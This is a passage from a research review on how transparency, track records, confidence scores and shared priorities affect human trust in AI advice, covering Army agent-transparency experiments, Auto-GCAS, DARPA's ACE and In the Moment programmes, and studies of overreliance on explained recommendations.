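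The model's aim, like DARPA's, was for operators to accept an agent's plans when they were right and override them when they were wrong. Chen and colleagues also noted that when there are more than two options, an operator can rightly reject a bad plan and then replace it with another bad one. They did not expect transparency to raise trust in general, because learning more about an unreliable agent should make people trust it less.

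The researchers expected extra information to increase the operator's workload, and they collected ideas for displays that people could read quickly. One idea was to draw larger icons for vehicles that could reach the target sooner, and to use each icon's opacity to show how well the vehicle suited the task. An operator could then see at a glance why the agent had not chosen the nearest vehicle.

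Uncertainty is harder to display. A rise in the chance of success from 95 to 99 per cent looks small, but it cuts the risk of failure from 1 in 20 to 1 in 100. Chen and colleagues recommended that military displays give the chance of success rather than the chance of failure, because people take greater risks when they are trying to avoid a loss. But that wording might make operators less likely to refuse bad plans, which the display is supposed to help them do, because a 90 per cent chance of success may be easier to accept than a 10 per cent chance of failure.

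### Choosing between two plans

The best results come from an experiment by Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*. College students played an operator directing several kinds of unmanned vehicle. For each mission, a simulated agent recommended Plan A, with Plan B as a second choice. The students compared the plans on factors such as speed, sensor coverage and the vehicles' capabilities. They also received intelligence messages, only some of which were relevant.

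Each student used three displays, with eight missions on each. The simplest showed only the plan. Another added the agent's reasons, in a text box and a chart of the factors it had weighed. The most detailed also gave projections and their uncertainty, with statements such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed".

Outside information, such as the commander's intentions, made Plan A the wrong choice in three of every eight missions. The students could therefore catch the agent's mistakes, just as the operator who knew about the ambush could.

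Bhaskara gives the acceptance and rejection rates for the two fuller displays and their improvement over the simplest one. The other figures below follow from these by arithmetic:

| Measure | Plan only | Plan and reasons | Plan, reasons, projections and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 76% | 87% | 89% |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 55% | 67% | 81% |
| All recommendations accepted | 64% | 67% | 63% |
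| Correct final choices | 68% | 80% | 86% |

The students accepted about as many recommendations with the fullest display as with the simplest, but they were much better at choosing which ones to accept. The gap between their acceptance rates for right and wrong advice grew from 31 percentage points to 70. This is very close to what DARPA later hoped explanations would achieve. The students also outperformed the agent, since always choosing Plan A would have been right 62.5 per cent of the time.

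Adding reasons significantly increased both how often students accepted good plans and how often they rejected bad ones. Adding projections and uncertainty also significantly increased how often they rejected bad plans, but made almost no difference to how often they accepted good ones. Neither addition slowed the students down or increased the workload they reported.

The agent's high error rate made the students' contribution look larger than it would be with a better agent. Students who accepted and rejected advice at the same rates as in the study would do better than the agent alone only if it was right less than about 88 per cent of the time. People might also check less carefully if mistakes were rare.

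The trust questionnaire asked separately about the agent's analysis and its decisions. Trust in the analysis did not change, as the researchers had expected, because the supporting information was always accurate. Trust in the decisions was higher with the fullest display than with the plan alone, although the agent made the same proportion of mistakes with both. The laboratory's own review, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), suggests this may be because people trust an agent more if its display shows when it is uncertain. They would then be trusting it to signal its limits, without expecting every plan to be right.

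Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with a revised interface that separated projections from uncertainty. All the displays gave the agent's reasons. One added the expected success of each plan, and another also added the agent's uncertainties and the assumptions it made about them. For example, it was uncertain how long a search would take and assumed that the vehicles would find the man quickly.

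As in the original experiment, people made the best decisions when they had the most information, and their workload did not increase. But this time they took significantly longer to respond. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), an earlier report on the interface, also found that the interface seemed less usable when it showed uncertainty, even though performance improved.

### Convoys and complacency

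The laboratory's convoy experiments gave a less favourable result. They used RoboLeader, software that plans routes for a team of robots and passes on the operator's orders. Earlier studies had found that RoboLeader reduced operators' workload, but that operators tended to follow it uncritically when it was highly autonomous.

Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, tested whether people would be more careful if an agent, RoboLeader, gave reasons for its advice. Participants supervised a simulated convoy of one manned ground vehicle, one unmanned ground vehicle and one drone. RoboLeader sometimes recommended a different route, which the participant had to accept or reject. Participants also watched for threats and answered messages from their commander, ignoring messages meant for other units.

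Each participant saw one of three kinds of message. The shortest contained only RoboLeader's recommendation to change the convoy's path. Another kind added the reason, such as dense fog in the area. The longest also included when RoboLeader had received the information, for example one hour earlier.

In the first experiment, participants had information about possible events on their current route but none about the alternative. People who saw the reason for a recommendation accepted significantly fewer bad recommendations than those who saw only the advice. They did not reject significantly more good ones, so there is no sign that they had just become more suspicious. This is better than the Rutgers result with Bayesian teaching, where explanations helped people predict more of a classifier's errors but fewer of its correct answers. Still, on an overall score that combined good recommendations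 accepted and bad ones rejected, the group that saw reasons did only marginally better than the group that didn't.

Adding the time of the report removed most of the benefit. People who saw both the reason and the time accepted more bad recommendations than those who saw only the reason, and not significantly fewer than those who saw no reason.

Trust ratings were misleading here. The group that saw only the reason accepted the fewest bad recommendations but gave the lowest trust ratings. The group that also saw the time gave the highest. In Mercado's experiment, by contrast, the display with the highest trust ratings also led to the best decisions.

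In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes. Reasons now had little overall effect on complacency, possibly because people could compare the routes themselves. Results also depended more on the person. Participants had filled in a questionnaire beforehand about their tendency to be complacent, and among those who received reasons, low scorers did better than high scorers. According to the 2018 review, the reasons seemed to harm the high scorers more than they helped anyone. As before, adding the time of the report seemed to make people more complacent, and they performed worse and decided faster.

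*Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) claims that operators' performance "consistently" improved across the laboratory's studies as agents became more transparent. This fits the studies of several vehicles but is hard to reconcile with the convoy experiments, in which the most detailed message was not the best.

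### Why more information can stop helping

Two other studies help explain the difference. In one, by Selkowitz and colleagues, participants watched for threats while monitoring a robot that carried supplies for an infantry squad. The researchers paused the simulation and asked what the robot was doing, why, and what would happen next. Participants did best on the last two questions when the display included the robot's predictions. Adding information about uncertainty did not improve their answers further.

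This is weaker evidence than the experiments with recommendations, because the participants did not have to accept or reject anything. Some of the questions were also about predicted outcomes, which made them easier to answer when the display already showed the predictions.

In the other study, Wright and colleagues had people plan routes for a team of soldiers. In one version, the soldiers had a robot with them. Bhaskara reports that participants in that version used less fuel when the display showed the reasoning behind the agent's suggestions than when it only coloured the routes by their relative demands on energy and time. When a bar graph also showed how each choice would affect the whole mission's supplies, they used more fuel than with the explanation alone. Battery use did not differ significantly between the displays, and neither did total resource use in a version without the robot.

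| Task | What the display added to the reasons | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Two plans, original study | Projections and uncertainty | People rejected more bad plans |
| Two plans, follow-up | Projections, then uncertainty | Decisions were best with both, but slower |
| Convoy, first experiment | Time of the report | People accepted more bad advice |
| Squad robot | Predictions, then uncertainty | Predictions improved understanding, but uncertainty added nothing |
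| Soldiers' route, with robot | Effect on the mission's supplies | People used more fuel |

The most detailed display contained something different in almost every study. The results therefore show that some additions helped and others did harm, not that performance rises and then falls as the amount of information increases.

Wright and colleagues blame ambiguity for the convoy result. If RoboLeader recommends avoiding fog and the report is an hour old, the fog may have cleared or got worse. The operator has no way to tell which, and it is easy to go along with the advice. In the two-plan experiment, the statement about fog named a specific factor, speed, which the students could weigh against what else they knew. But ambiguity is a less convincing explanation for the soldiers' extra fuel, since the bar graph showed the consequences of each route directly.

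Bhaskara suggests that too much information may also overwhelm operators, but the evidence is mixed. In the two-plan, squad and convoy studies, participants did not report a higher workload with more detailed displays. In the second convoy experiment, people decided faster with the longest messages, which suggests they were checking less rather than struggling through more text. Some people took longer in the follow-up to the two-plan experiment, but they also made better decisions.

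Extra detail also adds time and effort to some military tasks. The 2018 review describes an experiment by Helldin and colleagues in which people identified targets with the help of an automated classifier. Information about the classifier's uncertainty and the accuracy of its sensors improved their performance and raised their trust, but also slowed them down and increased their workload. These drawbacks matter less when an operator has minutes to choose a plan than when an operator has seconds to identify an aircraft.

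A detailed message may also look more thorough than it is. Seeing the exact time of a report might make people assume that RoboLeader had taken the report's age into account. The high trust ratings in that group fit this explanation, but the experiment did not test it directly. If it is right, the extra line did harm by making the advice seem more plausible without helping people judge it.

The studies suggest that designers should choose what information to show based on the decision it supports. If an agent shows what it considered, the operator can spot what it left out. A statement of uncertainty is useful if it identifies something the operator can check. A designer cannot tell whether a display will help just from knowing that it covers all three SAT levels.

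### Simulated agents and accurate explanations

The experiments gave explanations an advantage they would not have with a real learned agent. In Mercado's study, the agent's recommendations were sometimes wrong, but the information it gave to support them, such as a vehicle's speed, was always correct. Participants only had to notice that something was missing from the agent's reasoning, not whether the stated reasons were false or unrelated to the recommendation.

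Some of the studies of game-playing agents showed that an explanation generated from a learned agent can fail in both of these ways. The Army's results show how people use accurate explanations, but they are much weaker evidence of how people would use a mixture of accurate and inaccurate ones.

The researchers also decided when the simulated agent would be wrong and why. This let them measure correct acceptance and correct rejection precisely, which many of the later studies in DARPA's programme did not do. But it meant that participants usually had the information they needed to catch the error. In the field, an agent and its operator may both lack the same fact, in which case reading the agent's reasons would not help.

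The two-plan experiments tested students, but IMPACT, the system on which the task was based, was designed for trained military personnel. Trained operators might interpret the time of a report better than students would, because they know how quickly reports go out of date. They might also have habits that make them ignore a display. Bhaskara's review called for tests under time pressure and heavier workloads, and for direct measurements of whether transparency improves an operator's mental model.

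Some of the laboratory's reports also confused calibrated trust with trust in general. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Operator Trust* (2015), an early study of an autonomous robot, found that people who saw more information reported higher trust, and concluded that the information was effective for "appropriate trust calibration". A year earlier, the laboratory had warned against expecting trust to rise with transparency. Its results on trust also varied. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) reports that adding information about uncertainty to a display did not raise trust further.

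Researchers outside the Army have since used the SAT model to design their own tests. Eight years after the model appeared, Daronnat's *Comparing levels and types of situational awareness* (2022) examined which levels of information support people best, and whether it is better to describe a situation or to recommend what to do about it. Online participants completed a task on a two-dimensional display with help from agents.

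In its 2018 review, the laboratory revised the model to make communication two-way. An operator who sees that a plan depends on three constraints could tell the agent to ignore one and ask for a new plan. IMPACT's interfaces already let operators change the constraints and request more detail about the reasons for a plan. This partly avoids the need to choose one amount of information for everyone, since an operator can start with a short reason and ask for more when something looks wrong. But the operator has to notice the problem first, and the complacent participants in the convoy experiments were the least likely to ask.

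## Trust built without explanations: fighter pilots and delegated decisions

An F-16 pilot who has blacked out in a hard turn cannot read an explanation, so the US Air Force built software that takes the controls without giving one. The test pilots who flew with it came to trust it. DARPA has since tried two other ways to build trust. It put pilots in aircraft with an AI to see when they would rely on it, and it funded algorithms that match the priorities of the people who delegate to them. If people can rely on machines sensibly in these ways, the case for explanations depends on what they add to these methods.

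### A system that takes the controls

Pilots sometimes fly working aircraft into the ground, usually because they are disoriented or have lost consciousness under high G-forces. Earlier safety systems sounded a warning, which was useless to an unconscious pilot and often a false alarm. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 G and hands back control.

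*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) lists the system's design rules in order of priority: do no harm, do not get in the pilot's way, and avoid the ground. Avoiding the ground comes last because pilots can turn the system off, and probably would if it kept interrupting them.

The hardest design problem was deciding when the system should take over. Earlier systems had used height above the ground, which is a poor guide. At 150 metres, a jet descending at 10 metres per second has 15 seconds left, while one diving at 150 metres per second has only one second. The Auto-GCAS team used the time left before impact instead, and ran flight tests to find out when a takeover would be too early. Pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they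 had pulled up sooner or later than they intended.

The team called the resulting margin the nuisance budget. It starts when pilots would no longer consider a recovery premature and ends at the last moment when the hardest possible pull-up would still clear the ground. If pilots would accept a takeover 1.5 seconds before that last moment, a takeover three seconds before it would be a nuisance, and any takeover after it would be too late.

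The system shows the pilot only two arrow-shaped marks on the head-up display, which move toward each other as a takeover approaches. They show what the system will do, much like the third level of the Army's transparency model, but not why.

### Why test pilots came to trust it

Lyons and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 experimental test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base. The pilots' trust depended most on whether the system avoided false alarms. They also valued its reliability, which they had seen in testing, and liked that it pulled up the way they had learned to. The marks on the display helped them anticipate when it would take over.

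These pilots had real experience of a dangerous system, unlike the participants in most studies of explanations. But the interviews only record what the pilots said about their own trust. Nobody compared pilots who had the marks with pilots who did not, so the interviews cannot show how much trust the display added. Test pilots also know far more about a new system than most of the people who will fly with it. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) later reported on interviews with F-16 pilots in the first year of a field study of their trust in the system.

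In *711 HPW researches Human-Machine Trust*, an article from Wright-Patterson AFB, where he worked, Lyons recalls that pilots initially disliked Auto-GCAS because it took full control of their aircraft, and he points to the lives it has saved. The Air Force began fitting the system to F-16s in September 2014, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that it saved two pilots within four months. A save is persuasive because it is fairly clear what would have happened without the system. It is weaker evidence of reliability, which also depends on how often the system should have acted and did not. The developers designed Auto-GCAS to prevent up to 98 per cent of the accidents in the historical record, but that figure does not measure its success rate in service.

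The record could also encourage overtrust. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who believe the system will always save them may fly more aggressively, and might use the marks on the display to judge how close to the ground they can go. The designers assumed that pilots would fly as they had before, so if pilots change how they fly, past accidents become less useful for predicting future ones.

Auto-GCAS is unusually easy to trust on its record because it has one job and one manoeuvre, and pilots agree on what counts as a mistake.

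### Measuring trust in a dogfight

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme gave AI a much broader job. Defense One's *US Military Testing Whether Human Pilots Can Trust Robot Wingmen* (2019) describes a future in which fighter pilots command drones and work more like team captains. The programme used dogfighting to test whether pilots would trust an AI enough to work this way.

Pilots cannot fill in a questionnaire during a dogfight, so the researchers looked for signs of trust in what pilots did and how their bodies reacted. At the University of Iowa, test pilots flew in a two-seat L-29 jet with sensors in the cockpit. According to *Automating Flight Control*, an article on the trials, DARPA was looking at a measure from self-driving cars, the distance travelled before a person takes over. It was also looking at where the pilot's head was pointing, because a pilot who trusts the AI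 should be willing to look away and do other work.

These measures are hard to interpret on their own. If two pilots each take over from the AI in 5 of 20 fights, one might do so when the AI is about to make a mistake and the other when it is flying well. They have the same takeover rate, but only the first pilot's trust is well placed. Physiological signals have a similar problem, because a hard turn can raise a pilot's heart rate whether or not the pilot is worried about the AI. A review by Ficke finds that no single approach to measuring trust in human-machine teams is comprehensive.

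The contractor SoarTech led the first phase of the trust research. According to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human*, the researchers modelled pilots' trust from their physiological data and their interactions with the system. The next step was to compare that trust with the algorithms' abilities, as calibration requires.

Another limitation of the L-29 trials was that a safety pilot carried out the AI's commands. The test pilots may therefore have been trusting the safety pilot as well as the software.

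DefenseScoop's *DOD issues open call to industry seeking new tools* reports that ACE's software later controlled the X-62A, a modified F-16, during test flights in December 2022. The flights did not by themselves show how far a pilot would trust the software in combat, or whether that trust would be justified.

Public accounts of ACE describe its methods for measuring trust in more detail than its results. One published result comes from DARPA-funded work on the same problem by Thomas Schnell of the University of Iowa and a colleague at Edwards. In Smith and Schnell's *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, participants did other combat tasks while the aircraft manoeuvred, with and without a system designed to direct their attention. With the system, they performed better, reported a lower workload and trusted the aircraft more.

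Performance rose along with trust, which is encouraging. However, the tasks did not involve flying, so the higher scores mean that participants used their attention well while the AI flew the aircraft. That is valuable when the AI is flying well. To show that the extra trust was well placed, an experiment would also need to have the AI fly badly at times and record whether pilots noticed.

### Delegating to an algorithm with similar priorities

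Battlefield medics often have to choose which patient to treat first when experts would disagree about the answer. An algorithm can't build up a simple record of correct answers to such questions, so DARPA's In the Moment programme tests whether medics will delegate these decisions to an algorithm that shares their priorities. Turek (2024), who described the programme for DARPA, defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm. This definition is closer to reliance than to the attitude most questionnaires measure.

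The researchers describe a person's priorities as a set of attributes, such as risk aversion or a preference for saving the most lives. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) introduced triage scenarios in which each possible answer reflects a high or low level of an attribute. According to *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, an account by the contractor Kitware, its software uses a language model to rate how strongly each option reflects an attribute, then a simple formula to pick the option closest to the person's own level. If a medic's level is 0.9 and the two options score 0.2 and 0.8, the software chooses the second.

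*ALIGN* (2025) describes a case in which a thief and the person who tried to stop him are both hurt, and the thief's injuries are worse. An unadjusted model prioritizes the thief. A model with a high setting for "moral desert" prioritizes the other person, because that person has more "moral merit". Some medics would strongly object to the second decision, and a clear explanation of it would not change their minds. This is the best argument for matching a machine's priorities to those of its users, since people can understand a machine and still disagree with it.

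To measure the match, Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, gave people a series of triage decisions and turned each person's answers into a probability distribution. They compared this with the algorithm's distribution using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{M(x)}+\tfrac12\sum_x Q(x)\log_2\frac{Q(x)}{M(x)}, \qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

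*P* describes the person's choices, *Q* the algorithm's, and *M* is their average. The result is 0 if the two patterns are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Suppose a medic chooses the option that saves the most lives 80 per cent of the time. An algorithm that does so 60 per cent of the time has a divergence of about 0.03, and one that does so 20 per cent of the time has a divergence of about 0.28. The formula does not take into account whether patients survive.

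### Did similar priorities make people delegate?

Cohn and colleagues first tested 32 people, including military medics, emergency physicians, nurses and paramedics, on two attributes: a preference for saving the most lives and a preference for patients likely to recover a good quality of life. Participants saw the decisions of unnamed decision-makers, with no explanations, and rated how much they trusted each decision-maker. Similarity between participant and decision-maker did not significantly predict trust for either attribute. The measurements may have been too rough, because each person answered only about 12 questions per attribute and the team estimated that an accurate profile needed 30 to 50.

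In the next study, the team simplified the scenarios and added scores for the severity of each patient's injuries. Similarity now predicted trust and delegation for saving lives, but the results for quality of life were weak or inconsistent. The team then devised a new way to score the attributes and reanalysed the same data, and similarity predicted both trust and delegation for both attributes. The new method may well be better, but the team developed it after seeing disappointing results, so testing it on new participants would be a much stronger test.

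*Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, a set of slides by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, reports a separate evaluation with 64 military medical personnel, most of them probably combat medics. The researchers assessed each person on different attributes, including how much they favour patients from their own unit and how much they consider a patient's responsibility for the situation. They then showed each person decisions from an algorithm that matched their attributes, one that did not, and an unadjusted baseline.

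The correlation between similarity and trust was 0.22 when the algorithm was matched on one attribute and 0.23 when it was matched on several, so similarity accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in trust. Yet when participants had to choose between the matched algorithm and the baseline, they chose the matched one 85 per cent of the time.

These results are compatible because a forced choice shows which algorithm people prefer, however slightly, but not whether they would delegate to either. Someone who would rather make the decision personally still has to pick one. Kitware gives 85 per cent as the programme's target for its second phase, up from 60 per cent. The result matches that target but does not show how often medics would choose to delegate a real decision.

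Cohn and colleagues did not tell participants whether a decision-maker was human or AI, so participants may also have thought they were judging people. In DARPA (2022), Turek had described a blinded comparison that would also include a human triage professional. Blinding is a good way to isolate the effect of similar priorities, but medics in the field would know they were delegating to a machine, and some would be less willing to do so. A British trial with military medics used the programme's methods and revealed the AI only after the exercise, according to UK Defence Journal's *AI tested to support battlefield medical decisions*. The trial's researchers were still analysing the results.

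### Similarity and explanation in the same experiment

One In the Moment study, *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025), tested how explanations and similar choices together affect trust. Its 263 participants were civilians with no medical training. They made triage decisions, then rated their trust in a simulated decision-maker that had made either the same choice or the opposite one in a similar case. Some participants saw an explanation automatically, some could open one by pressing a button, and some had none.

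Among people with the button, agreement raised the odds of a higher trust rating by a factor of 1.87 (*p* = 0.02). When the decision-maker disagreed with them, people with no explanation had 0.64 times the odds of a higher rating of people with the button, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.10). Showing the explanation automatically made almost no difference compared with the button.

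Smith and colleagues conclude that explanations had the greatest effect when people already agreed with the decision-maker, but their estimates point slightly the other way. Removing the explanation lowered the odds of higher trust by about 36 per cent when the decision-maker disagreed with the participant, and by about 10 per cent when it agreed. This difference was far from significant (*p* = 0.36), so the experiment doesn't show that explanations work better in either case.

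Similarity may have built trust better than explanation did in this experiment, but the experiment measured trust and included no mistakes for anyone to catch.

DARPA has not settled which priorities matter. It told bidders for a follow-on project, "We need to understand what to align to" (*HR0011SB20254-10 Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions*, 2025). The project looks for characteristics of decision-makers that predict trust. In April 2026, CoVar (2026) announced that it had won a contract under the project to develop software called VectoredAI, but the press release reports no test of the software.

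### What a good record or shared priorities can miss

A track record mainly shows how well a machine performs, while similar priorities indicate something about its purpose. Explanations mostly concern how the machine works. A pilot who flies alongside an AI gets a short record and some sense of its habits, but may still not know why it behaves as it does.

A track record has an advantage over an explanation because people can count a black box's mistakes as easily as a simple program's, without needing a faithful account of how it works. In the question-answering experiment by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, seeing the model's record helped people more than explanations did.

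A record has to be long, however, and cover the right situations. A system that has worked in all of 50 independent trials could still have a true failure rate of almost 6 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Even that calculation assumes that future cases resemble past ones. The Amidar agent looked skilful until researchers moved the player or removed some enemies. Opponents in air combat have good reason to create situations the AI has not met before, so test flights are weaker evidence for a combat AI than for a system that keeps the aircraft from hitting the ground. An accurate explanation of what the AI depends on could help a pilot recognise when the AI's record no longer applies.

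People can trust a machine more because its priorities resemble theirs, even if it is no more reliable. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that a rational person deciding whether to delegate should weigh an agent's values against its accuracy and the actions available to it. Even when experts disagree about which patient to treat first, their assessments of how badly each patient is hurt can be right or wrong.

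An algorithm could have the same priority as a medic, saving the most lives, but mistake internal bleeding for bruising and leave that patient until last. It would score well for similarity, and the medic might readily delegate to it, but the patient could die. The triage experiments largely avoided this danger by describing the patients' injuries to participants, so they tested priorities much more than diagnosis. If the algorithm gave "bruising only" as its reason, a medic who had examined the patient could catch the error. According to Kitware, the second phase of In the Moment aims to let people delegate decisions without staying in the loop, so nobody would read the reason before the algorithm acted.

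## Controlled tests: do explanations help people refuse bad advice?

To test whether explanations help people refuse bad advice, researchers have to include some wrong advice, count how often people accept it, and compare people who see explanations with people who do not. Few studies in DARPA's programme did all three. Experiments by university and company researchers have come much closer, using everyday tasks, such as judging reviews, and participants recruited online.

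### When the AI is about as good as the person

The US Office of Naval Research helped to fund the largest of these experiments, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), which recruited 1,626 online workers. Each participant decided whether 50 beer reviews were mostly positive or negative, did the same for 50 book reviews, or answered 20 logic questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT).

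The researchers chose the questions so that the AI would be about as accurate as an unaided person. The AI was right on 84 per cent of the beer reviews and 84 per cent of the book reviews, while volunteers in a pilot study scored 87 and 85 per cent. On the LSAT questions, the AI scored 65 per cent and the volunteers 67 per cent.

Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, such as 63 per cent, and the rest saw both plus an explanation. For reviews, LIME highlighted the words that most supported the recommended label. Another version of the explanation also highlighted the words that supported the opposite label, and an "adaptive" version did so only when the AI's confidence was low. Each condition had about 100 people, who learned after every question whether they had been right.

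On beer reviews, people scored 82 per cent working alone and 89 per cent when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, which was better than either the person or the AI alone. When they also saw highlighted words as an explanation, they scored 88 per cent. On the other two tasks, people given advice with a confidence score also did better than either the person or the AI alone, with accuracy rising by a relative 2.2 per cent on book reviews and 20.1 per cent on LSAT questions. Explanations added no significant improvement on any task.

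The overall scores combine two opposite effects. Explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right, but less accurate on beer reviews and LSAT questions when it was wrong. Each beer review had only two possible labels, so the drop in accuracy there means people accepted more wrong advice. Bansal and colleagues conclude that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct.

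Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, highlighting the words behind its recommendation improved people's accuracy by 5 per cent compared with showing only the AI's confidence. Most people could judge these reviews correctly without help, so they may have noticed the AI's mistakes early and become wary of it. In a sample of written comments, 30 per cent of people who judged book reviews said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11 per cent of those who answered LSAT questions.

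People's accuracy did not improve significantly when one of the researchers picked out short, convincing phrases to replace LIME's highlights in the adaptive version. The LSAT explanations for right answers came from a test-preparation book, and the researchers wrote an argument for each wrong answer in the same style. Participants therefore saw a competent argument for whatever the AI recommended, and the argument's quality gave them little warning of a mistake. This is a good test of persuasive explanations but a harsh one for explanations in general, since a real system's reasons might sometimes look odd when it is wrong.

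### Why earlier studies looked more encouraging

Earlier experiments had often found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. Bansal and colleagues reviewed several of these experiments and found that the AI alone was more accurate than people were, with or without its advice. The first three rows below come from their review, and the last is their own result.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI and explanations |
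|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Predicting income | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Judging the nutrients in meals | 46% | 75% | 74% |
| Judging beer reviews | 82% | 84% | 88% |

A simple calculation shows why the first three results say little about judgement. Suppose someone takes the AI's answer at random in a share *p* of cases, and gives their own answer in the rest. If the AI's accuracy is *a* and the person's is *h*, their expected score is:

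$$\text{score}=p\,a+(1-p)\,h$$

For the fake hotel reviews, someone who blindly accepted the AI's answer 65 per cent of the time would have scored about 74.6 per cent, the same as the participants. Every 10-point increase in blind acceptance would add 3.6 points to the score. An explanation that only made people more compliant would therefore look very useful.

For the beer reviews, the same 10-point increase would add only 0.2 points. The formula always gives a score between *h* and *a*, so blind acceptance alone cannot produce complementary performance. People who beat both the AI and their own unaided score must have been choosing, to some extent, when to follow the AI's advice.

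### What a confidence score can do

The experiment on reviews was a demanding test of explanations because the people without them still saw the AI's confidence, which was a strong indicator of whether it was right. The AI was right on 24 of the 25 beer reviews on which it was most confident, and on 18 of the other 25.

Someone could use this by accepting the AI's answer on the first 25 and judging the rest themselves. If they were right on 82 per cent of those, they would score 89 per cent overall, the same as the participants who saw confidence scores. This is only a rough estimate, because the reviews the AI found difficult may also have been difficult for people. Of the 90 participants who mentioned confidence in their comments, 27 per cent reported using such a rule, with a threshold below which they were likely to distrust the AI.

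The scores were this useful partly because the researchers had corrected them using a separate set of reviews. The original model's confidence did not match how often it was right, a common fault in neural networks. A military classifier would need the same correction, and probably a new one whenever its surroundings or targets changed.

Good confidence scores can improve trust without improving decisions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, gave 72 online workers eight facts about each person, such as age and occupation, and asked them to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made their own prediction first and could then switch to the AI's. Some were told how many times out of 10 the AI was right about similar people.

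Without this information, people switched about equally often at every level of confidence, but with it they switched significantly more often when the AI was more than 80 per cent confident. The effect held even when participants had to decide whether to leave the prediction to the AI without seeing its answer. By the usual definition, their trust was better calibrated, but their final predictions were no more accurate.

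The reason is that people were less accurate than the AI at every level of confidence, even when the AI was unsure. They averaged 65 per cent against the AI's 75 per cent. If an AI has a 58 per cent chance of being right and a person has a 54 per cent chance, the person should still accept its advice, however doubtful it looks.

Some participants were told that their AI had no data on the person's marital status, the most informative of the eight facts, but this made no significant difference. The AI without this fact was almost as accurate as the version with all eight, so people had little to gain from knowing a fact it lacked.

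Calibrated trust improves decisions only if people are right in some of the cases where the AI is wrong. The students in the Army's two-plan experiment could be right when the agent was wrong because they had intelligence messages that it had not considered. An analyst with a report from another source may have the same advantage, but someone looking at the same blurred picture as the AI probably does not.

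Zhang and colleagues also tried SHAP explanations, which showed how much each fact pushed the AI's prediction up or down. The explanations improved neither calibration nor accuracy. But only nine people saw them, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

### Making people think before they see the advice

People may ignore the content of an explanation because reading it takes effort. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suggest that people usually form a general impression of an AI's competence instead of assessing each recommendation, and that an explanation may just strengthen that impression. They borrowed a remedy from medicine called cognitive forcing functions, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs, which make doctors stop and think when making a decision.

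The experiment asked online workers to look at pictures of meals, find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. It explained its suggested replacements by giving the reduction in carbohydrate and the similarity in flavour.

Three designs were meant to make people think. In one, participants had to answer before they saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds for it. In the last, they saw it only if they clicked a button. The analysis covered 199 people and combined these three designs, because their results did not differ significantly. These are the results for finding the right ingredient:

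| | No AI | Advice and explanation at once | Designs that made people think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the wrong advice | – | 64% | 48% |

People working alone found the right ingredient in about half the meals that the AI got wrong. When they saw its advice and explanation immediately, they found it in only 8 per cent. The designs that made people think significantly reduced this harm, but people still did considerably worse on those meals than they would have without any AI.

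Overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that people also rejected more good advice. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so accuracy on the rest apparently fell from about 72 to 67 per cent. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, also say the forcing designs reduce reliance on correct predictions.

Everyone who received advice also received an explanation, so the experiment cannot show that the explanations caused the overreliance. The advice alone might have misled people just as often.

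People may also not want the safer design. Those who trusted the AI more and liked the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. The forcing designs helped everyone on the simpler task of finding the ingredient. On the full task of choosing both an ingredient and its best replacement, they significantly improved results when the AI was wrong only for people who said they enjoyed mental effort. Similarly, in the Army's convoy experiments, the people most prone to complacency gained the least from extra information.

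### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people who accept bad advice are often making a reasonable choice about effort. They can do the task themselves, check the AI's answer, or accept it without checking. If checking the explanation takes as long as doing the task, many will accept the answer.

In a simplified version of this argument, checking is worthwhile if

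$$q\,B>c$$

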